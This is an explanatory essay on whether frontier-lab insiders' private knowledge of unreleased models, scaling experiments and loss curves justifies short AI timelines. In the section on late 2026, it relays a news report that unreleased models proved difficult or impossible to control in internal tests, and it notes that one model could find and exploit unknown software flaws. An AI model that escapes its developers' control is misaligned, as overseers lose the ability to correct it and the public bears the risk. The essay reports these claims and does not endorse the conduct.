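# What private knowledge inside frontier AI labs could justify short timelines

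## Why lab insiders might know something outsiders do not

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees use unreleased models, read the results of confidential experiments, and often know how much computing power the next model will get. Many of them also have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to match or pass human experts within a few years, well before most outsiders do. What they have seen may justify that forecast, but outsiders cannot examine the same evidence.

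Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults for *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Some of the difference over jobs may arise because an AI company employs many programmers, and AI already programs well.

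Experts and skilled forecasters are a stronger comparison than the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers from April and May 2026. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, expected it in 2047.

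### Which milestone, and how likely by when

A timeline is short when it puts AGI within a few years of the forecast date, but a single year leaves out most of a forecast. The institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median answers give a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Treating those answers as one person's forecast and multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the later 2050s, not in 2050.

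Changing the milestone can move the forecast by decades. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model that a lab keeps for its own use would not meet this definition, however capable it was.

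Forecasters who worry about AI speeding up its own development use milestones that occur inside the lab. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is a further step. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 the same forecasters moved their expected date for this milestone to 2027. A still more advanced milestone is AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. An insider who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and an economist who expects AGI in 2045 may disagree much less than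 the dates suggest, because a lab could automate its own research long before it sold a cheap substitute for every accountant and lawyer.

Even a single group of respondents can give inconsistent forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 50 percent chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people, but only a 20 percent chance by 2079 that it could automate every occupation, although occupations consist of tasks. They also gave a 25 percent chance of the all-tasks milestone by the early 2030s, but a 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. A timeline from anyone, including a lab insider, is close to useless as evidence unless it specifies an exact milestone.

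### How a lab makes a model, and what its staff learn on the way

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, in which the lab feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The pretraining loss measures the model's errors on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Because a full run is very expensive, labs first train a series of small models and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that relates the loss to the computing power, data and parameters used. They can then estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

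In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its output scores well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that programming and mathematics suit this stage because a computer can check the answers. The lab then tests the finished model for skills, faults and dangerous abilities, and decides whether to release it, to whom and at what price. These steps can take months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, in which Buck, an outside safety researcher, tries to estimate the value of insider access.

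Insiders can therefore know several different sorts of thing, each with some public counterpart.

| Private knowledge | What an insider can see | Nearest public counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the next model can do before its launch | Released models and their test scores |
| Scaling experiments | How loss and skills change as training runs grow | Published scaling laws |
| Compute plans | The size and timing of coming training runs | Company filings, data-centre construction |
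| Unpublished methods | Which training techniques work and which have failed | Research papers, open-weight models |
| Experience of AI-assisted research | How much of the lab's own work AI does, and how well | Surveys and trials with programmers |

No employee sees everything in the middle column. Labs restrict access to some projects even among their own staff, and an engineer at one company learns a rival's secrets through rumour, as outsiders do. Buck guesses that working at a lab in a technical role closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the lab's chief executive. Insiders therefore differ considerably in how much of the evidence they can see, and most know only one lab from the inside.

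### What outsiders already have

Private knowledge gives an advantage only where it adds to the public record, which is substantial. Much of that record comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark becomes less informative as models approach full marks, and this can happen fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. Capability indices get around this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score on a common scale.

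The research group Epoch AI maintains one such index, the ECI. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to the ECI and three other measures, then tested how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was a separate, steeper line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are weighted toward programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Even so, the evidence that progress had sped up was public.

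METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. METR researcher David Rein explains the procedure in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR collects tasks that take people from a few seconds to about ten hours. People with the relevant skills attempt many of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. It estimates times for the rest. AI models then try the same tasks. A model does well on short tasks and worse on longer ones, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time is its 50 percent time horizon.

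Picking out the file most likely to hold a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations takes an engineer about eight hours. In September 2025, Rein said the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous five or six years. By April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8-fold if it doubles every four.

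Outsiders can follow METR's time-horizon curve closely, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The tasks also come mostly from software, partly because METR worries most about software, cybersecurity and AI research, and partly because code is easy to mark. An insider who watches AI do real research every day might know something that the curve leaves out.

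Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, so outside researchers can run them, alter them and study how their developers used reinforcement learning. Buck argues that these models are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data, which suggests that the leading labs hold few decisive secrets. But he adds that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, so the models' scores may make the developers' own methods look better than they are.

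Publicly traded companies must also file accounts that anyone can read, showing their spending, revenue and large purchase commitments. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these about how much computing power is coming, but little about what it will produce. Expert surveys are another public source, though they collect opinions, and some of the experts work in the industry.

### The argument from private knowledge

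People often defer to those who have seen evidence they have not, as a patient who cannot read a scan defers to the radiologist who has read it. The same argument can be applied to people inside frontier AI labs, who may have seen evidence about timelines that outsiders have not.

1. Insiders expect powerful AI sooner than outsiders do.
2. Insiders hold evidence about AI progress that outsiders lack.
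3. That evidence explains why insiders expect powerful AI sooner.

*Therefore* outsiders should move their own timelines towards those of insiders.

One objection to premise 1 is that insiders disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. Every group judged this scenario the least likely, and opinions varied much more within groups than between them. This seems at odds with the Anthropic survey. But only 27 respondents came from the AI industry, some perhaps from start-ups, and the results combine them with 25 policy specialists. The rapid scenario also requires capable robots, and the survey closed in February 2026. The results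 are a reason to doubt that everyone in the industry thinks as Anthropic's staff do, but they cannot show what frontier researchers believe now.

One objection to premise 2 is that labs know little that outsiders do not. Kannegieter (2024) raised it in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a response to a former OpenAI employee who had forecast AGI by 2027. He argued that language models could not reason. He allowed that labs might have unpublished breakthroughs that solved this problem, but said that they should then publish them for scrutiny. He also cited Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. His article appeared in August 2024. The next month OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which Buck says had existed inside the company since at least November 2023. An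 outsider who had inferred from the lack of published evidence that labs had made no progress on reasoning would have been wrong. But Buck thinks competition now pushes labs to release models soon after they finish testing them, so o1 may be a poor guide to how much they hold back today.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the hardest to check. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Some participants attributed the divide to first-hand experience of rapid progress. Others said that believers are the ones who join the labs, or that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. One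 interviewee with lab experience remembered what models could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments against further progress that had since failed. Those memories are a real reason to expect a short timeline, but much of what the interviewee remembered was public, so an attentive outsider could remember it too.

Some outsiders have reached short timelines without a lab's data. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an Automated Coder, relying heavily on METR's published measurements. People can also agree about the measurements and still disagree about the future. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, is how much they think benchmark gains reveal about progress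 towards human-level AI. If insiders and outsiders differ in the same way, sharing the private data would not resolve their disagreement.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if insiders also interpret their evidence well. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but also have an incentive to hype and lack forecasting expertise. Their recent record is better than those weaknesses suggest. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters, AI experts and the public mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who read the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. But a group that always predicts fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast, with or without private knowledge.

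A more modest version of the argument does not need premise 3. The AI Futures Project asks readers to imagine that nobody at the AI companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029. That would be a good reason to doubt it, so the belief of some people there that it is possible must be at least slight evidence for it. The logic is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how surprising the insiders' belief is.

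Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider puts the chance of an Automated Coder by 2029 at 30 percent, and would lower it to 5 percent if she learned that no insider expected one. If she had thought it 60 percent likely that some insiders would expect one, learning that they do should raise her estimate to (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.05) / 0.60, or about 47 percent. If she had been 95 percent sure that some would, because labs attract people who expect it whatever the state of the technology, learning the same thing should raise her estimate only to about 31 percent.

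## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

An employee of a frontier lab may spend the spring working with a model that the public first sees in the summer. How much this helps the employee forecast depends on how long the delay before release usually is and how much AI improves in that time.

### The crystal-ball estimate

Buck suggests measuring an insider's advantage by imagining a choice between taking a job at a frontier lab, with the private information that staff normally get, and staying outside but knowing now everything he would otherwise know n months from now. His median guess is that he would have no preference between the two if n were 2.5, but he says he is not very sure of it.

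The number is low partly because a job at one lab gives access to only that lab's secrets, whereas the crystal ball shows what every company will have announced. It is also low because Buck thinks labs now release models quickly and hold few decisive secrets. Insiders can be surprised too. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people expected, including staff at American labs.

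Buck, though, values information by how much it helps him make AI go well, not by how much it helps him forecast AGI. The private knowledge he ranks highest concerns safety, such as how labs shape a model's character and how their managers react to signs of misbehaviour. He ranks knowledge of what models can do second. For someone in the same job who cared only about timelines, n could be smaller, because the safety knowledge would no longer count, or larger, because a lab's compute plans reach further ahead than its next model.

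The estimate also depends on who is making it. Buck talks to lab researchers all the time and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks of important secrets. An economist who follows AI through the newspapers would learn more from a lab job, so her n would be higher. Buck says the lab staff he has asked gave a similar median answer, but he asked informally and would like someone to run a proper survey. He also wrote before the large advances of autumn 2026. The newest model he mentions is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from that spring.

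### GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos

Dated cases offer a rough check on the estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks, says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. Some people outside OpenAI also knew about GPT-4 before its release, because the company began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022 and eventually involved more than 50. OpenAI kept adjusting the model and did not test the launch version until 10 March 2023, so staff did not have the finished product for the full seven months.

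The gap for o1 was about ten months, measured from a leak to the public release. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a Reuters story on 23 November 2023 about a secret OpenAI project called Q*. Researchers had reportedly told the board about a breakthrough on the project just before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Buck counts Q* as the start of the work that OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024.

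Outsiders therefore knew early that Q* existed, but they knew little about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, the system could solve simple mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the researchers' letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Readers of these stories could not tell whether Q* was a curiosity or the beginning of a new way to train models, while staff close to the project could watch it improve. The ten months run from an early result to a product, so they do not mean that OpenAI had a finished o1 throughout.

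Claude Mythos Preview had a shorter gap. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that staff could use an early version from 24 February. It published the card, with detailed test results, six weeks later, on 7 April. Buck rounds this gap to one month. The public still could not use the model. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

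The public got access to a comparable model on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its filters switched users to an older, weaker model on certain topics, including cybersecurity, biology and some of the work of building frontier language models, such as designing pretraining systems. Outsiders therefore could not find out how well the new model could help build its successor simply by asking Fable 5 to try. Much of that information, which is among the most useful for forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, stayed private after the release.

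These cases suggest that a lead of one to ten months is realistic, but they can't show the average lead. Buck picked GPT-4 and o1 because they were big examples, and more ordinary models may have reached the public faster.

### Signs of a wider gap in late 2026

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the labs, said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that many employees no longer believed the labs could release them safely. People inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

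An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model behind it, so these results are much better evidence of ability than an employee's description of the model. However, someone would have to give the same problems to the best public models, with as much computing power and expert help, to learn how far ahead the private models are.

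Mills reports no such comparison, and the article gives no test scores, training completion dates or estimate of the gap in months. The accounts of the people Mills spoke to are some evidence, but those who tell a reporter that a model is dangerous are probably more alarmed than their average colleague. First impressions can also be wrong. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a reader's commentary, quotes Anthropic's finding that staff credited Mythos Preview with several large research successes in the first weeks of internal use, but the claims did not hold up.

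Even if the private models are far ahead, the public may not be waiting longer for them than before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees its private results, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. If the pace of progress doubled, a three-month lead would contain twice as much progress as before. Employees would then be right to say that their models had pulled further ahead, even though the public still received each one three months later. The Axios report is therefore fairly good evidence that the gap in ability is large, but weak evidence of how many months it spans.

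### What narrows the gap and what widens it

A lab that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival that does not. Buck thinks this risk would now prevent OpenAI from keeping a leading model to itself for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Even free models are close behind. Epoch AI calculated that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by six on a stricter definition of catching up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag at 93 days on 3 December. If open-weight developers keep up this pace and a lab releases nothing new for half a year, anyone will probably be able to download a model as good as the one it sells.

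But private use of a model can also help a lab compete. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the company's Astra model was probably its biggest competitive advantage before the model's general release. Productivity had risen so much, he wrote, that his team brought some plans forward by six months. Buck leaves this benefit out of his 2.5 months because he counts only what insiders learn, not what they can do with the newest model.

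Buck expects the gap to shrink at first and then perhaps grow. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to give it a secure lead, that company will feel less pressure to release anything. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, thinks the gap will widen by default, because a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't improve the next model. The lab has to build safety filters and user interfaces, settle legal questions and train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. Patel adds that if each release threatens more people's jobs, labs may fear a public or government reaction that they could avoid by using their models privately. Patel makes this prediction in support of a proposal to bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

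Safety delays widen the gap only when they come between training and release, as they did for Mythos Preview. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment. That delays access for employees as much as for the public, because the model has not been trained yet. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. This limits what insiders can do with their lead but does not bring the release closer.

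If a government requires a review of a model before release, insiders have it for longer before the public does. Other rules can help outsiders learn more about models that stay private. Buck gives the example of SB 53, a California law that requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Amodei has also promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

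### What a few months can do to a forecast

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AGI in 2050, 20 years later than an insider who expects it in 2030. If the insider's only advantage is knowing things ten months early, the expert should learn the same things and move to 2030 within ten months. By the time of the survey, GPT-4 had been public for three years and o1 for a year and a half. The experts had had plenty of time to learn whatever insiders learned early from those models, and their median was still 2050.

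Insiders always have a newer model than the public does, but outsiders know that and can allow for it. As an invented example, suppose AGI is 120 points above today's best public model on some capability index, and public models gain one point a month. An outsider who extends this trend expects AGI in 120 months. Now suppose a lab is three months ahead, and an employee looks up the score of its unreleased model.

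If the model is three points above the public one, it is where the outsider's trend puts public models in three months, so the employee has no reason to expect AGI sooner than the outsider does. Suppose instead that it is six points above. If this is a single jump and progress then returns to one point a month, public models will gain six points in three months and need another 114 months to gain the rest. AGI then arrives in 117 months, three months earlier than the outsider expected. If progress has permanently doubled to two points a month, the remaining 114 points take only 57 months, and AGI arrives in 60.

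The employee has seen one score, which is compatible with both 117 months and 60. A preview of the next model therefore justifies a forecast that is years shorter only if the employee has a good reason, beyond the preview itself, to think the faster pace will last.

Real scores are also less precise than these invented ones. On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a gain of just under one point a month. At that rate, Buck's 2.5 months correspond to about 2.4 points. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone is 155.4 to 165.8, so an insider could hardly distinguish a 2.4-point gain from measurement error.

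A lead of a given length means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. METR's time horizon has doubled repeatedly. If it doubles every d months, a model that is L months ahead has a horizon 2^(L/d) times as long. The table applies this formula to Buck's estimate and to o1's ten-month lead. The first two doubling times are the estimates from September 2025 and April 2026, and the third is hypothetical.

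| Time horizon doubles every | Advantage from a 2.5-month lead | Advantage from a 10-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 months | 2.4 times | 32 times |

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, an insider who is 2.5 months ahead sees a model somewhat better than the public one. If it doubles every two months and the insider is ten months ahead, the insider's model can manage tasks that take a person a full working week, while the public one struggles with anything over about an hour and a quarter.

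A lead also matters more when the milestone is close. A lead of two and a half months is about 1 percent of the time to a milestone 20 years away, but about 10 percent for one that is two years away. If a lab built a superhuman AI researcher, its staff could know months before anyone else. An insider's view is therefore much more useful for predicting whether a lab will automate its research by next summer than for predicting whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050.

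## Predicting the next model from internal scaling experiments

Employees with access to an unreleased model can see what AI can do today. They can also learn something about future models from scaling experiments, which researchers use to estimate a large model's loss before training it. Labs can predict fairly well how much the loss will fall as computing power increases. But timelines depend on what models can do, and labs are much worse at predicting that from the loss.

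### From small runs to a large one

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a loss. At each point in a text the model has not seen, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a 40 percent probability would have a loss of 0.92. At 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69.

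To forecast the loss of a large model, a lab takes three steps:

1. It trains a series of small models in the same way, each with a different amount of compute, and measures their loss on the same text.
2. It fits a curve to the results, such as L(C) = c + aC^(−b), where L is the loss and C is the compute. The floor, c, is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The numbers a and b describe how far above the floor the curve starts and how quickly it falls.
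3. It puts the compute planned for the large model into the formula.

Suppose the loss above the floor is 0.8 at one unit of compute and 0.4 at 100 units. Multiplying the compute by 100 halved this loss, so another factor of 100 should halve it again, to 0.2 at 10,000 units. In the formula, a is 0.8 and b is about 0.15.

However, a lab can't measure the floor directly. It measures only the total loss and has to infer the floor from that. If the total loss is 1.8 and then 1.4, a floor of 0.8 or 1.2 fits those two results as well as the true floor of 1.0, with different values of a and b.

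| Assumed floor | Loss at 1 unit | Loss at 100 units | Forecast at 10,000 units | Forecast at 100 million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 (true) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.27 | 1.21 |

At 10,000 units the forecasts are only about 0.1 apart, but small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. If the true floor is 1.0, reaching a loss of 1.16 would take about 44,000 units, more than four times what the lab had planned. A lab that wrongly assumed a floor of 1.2 would also conclude that it had almost nothing left to gain after 10,000 units, when the loss could still fall a good deal.

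More small runs help researchers estimate the loss floor if the runs are precise enough. At ten units of compute, the loss should be 1.566 if the floor is 1.0 and 1.575 if it is 0.8. Random variation of 0.01 between runs would hide that difference. The curve also describes only one way of training, so researchers have to fit a new curve if they find a better design or better data.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

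OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of this kind. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. They based the prediction on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it was very close.

The researchers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

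This result was impressive but narrow. Researchers can't extrapolate a success rate if every small model scores zero, so the method is least useful for abilities that no existing model has, which are often the ones that matter most for a timeline.

The report also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

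### From loss to abilities

Later experiments on smaller models have tested how well researchers can forecast benchmark scores. The newest, from December 2025, used models with up to 17 billion parameters. Fitting a curve directly from compute to accuracy gave better forecasts than first predicting the loss and then converting it into accuracy, because the errors in the two steps compounded.

Other researchers have tried to make skills more predictable by giving models many attempts at each problem. With more attempts, the success rate follows a simple curve more closely as compute grows. The extra attempts help distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries from one that never does, since the two look the same after a single try. Adding details about the training data, such as the share of code, also improved forecasts by 3 to 28 percent over those based only on the model's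 size and the amount of data.

In an earlier experiment, researchers forecast the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on eight tests. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of the tests but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. An error of that size could make a model look a generation better or worse than it is.

A precise loss prediction can still give a poor forecast of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Two models that both give the correct answer a probability of 40 percent have the same loss on that answer, but one may get the question right and the other wrong. If the first spreads the remaining 60 percent evenly over three wrong answers, its top choice is correct. If the second gives 45 percent to a single wrong answer, it picks that answer instead.

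Some abilities also seem to appear only when the loss falls below a certain level. In experiments on 12 sets of test questions, models only began to do better than chance on some tasks once their loss fell below a threshold. A lab whose small models all had losses above that threshold would see no sign of the improvement to come.

But loss is still informative. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss before post-training and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent of the rate at which the best open-weight score rose, so someone who tracked only loss would have missed about half of the progress.

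### The curve that OpenAI published

Outsiders could not see how the loss of OpenAI's models had changed over time until the company's chief scientist released the figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that labs should use loss to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought the need for common standards was more urgent.

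*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level of loss. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively step by step. Below 0.8, models became far better at cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve problems that had been open for years.

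These changes look small when expressed as probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent. Nobody would guess from that difference of ten percentage points that the later model could produce new mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

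According to 杨's summary, Pachocki also accepts that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on text. He thinks that as models approach it, a tiny fall in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence. If so, abilities could become harder to predict from loss just as models become more powerful.

Three researchers at METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, fitted a trend to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). OpenAI had measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The trend excludes an unreleased model that had the lowest loss, 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model.

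### Why the loss began to fall faster

One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. This would be the strongest support for a short timeline, because each new model would help build the next and the loss might fall even faster. Pachocki says AI has started to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that fundamental advances could come in an avalanche as early as 2027. But he describes the avalanche as still to come, so his essay is only weak evidence that AI caused most of the fall in loss in 2026.

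On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had saved up, and used computing power it previously couldn't put to good use.

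The dates are compatible with this account. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. That would leave time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. gw does not claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it. The account also fits Mowshowitz's reading of the chart. He sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and a large improvement after that.

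If OpenAI was catching up, its underlying rate of progress was slower than the fastest part of the curve suggests. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.761, an average of 0.04 a year. That is about twice the rate METR found before the bend, but a quarter of the rate after it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November, an unreleased model had reached 0.225,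 a decline of about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier rate.

Even this doubling depends on unreleased models. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.237, so loss among released models has fallen by between 0.02 and 0.03 a year since April, little faster than before. Anthropic's scientists also had AI assistants, so if AI-assisted research were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold increase, Anthropic's progress would probably have sped up more than it did. Its smaller speedup makes the catching-up explanation more likely, though AI could still have contributed at both companies.

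The bend could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change would distort comparisons between GPT-4 and later models, but it would not produce a bend two years afterwards.

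Ord has also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code. Their loss on code could then fall quickly while their ability to predict other text improved much less. Ivanov's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because his results were much the same whether he measured loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other material. However, he tested open-weight models on public data, so he could not rule out the problem in OpenAI's own measurements.

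OpenAI's staff are in a much better position to choose between these explanations. They know how much compute went into each model, which Raschka would like to see on the chart. They can also check the loss on other kinds of text and trace where the important improvements came from. The answer matters for forecasting because progress should slow when the backlog runs out if OpenAI has mostly been using one up, but not if AI is doing more and more of the research.

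### Why equal loss can hide unequal ability

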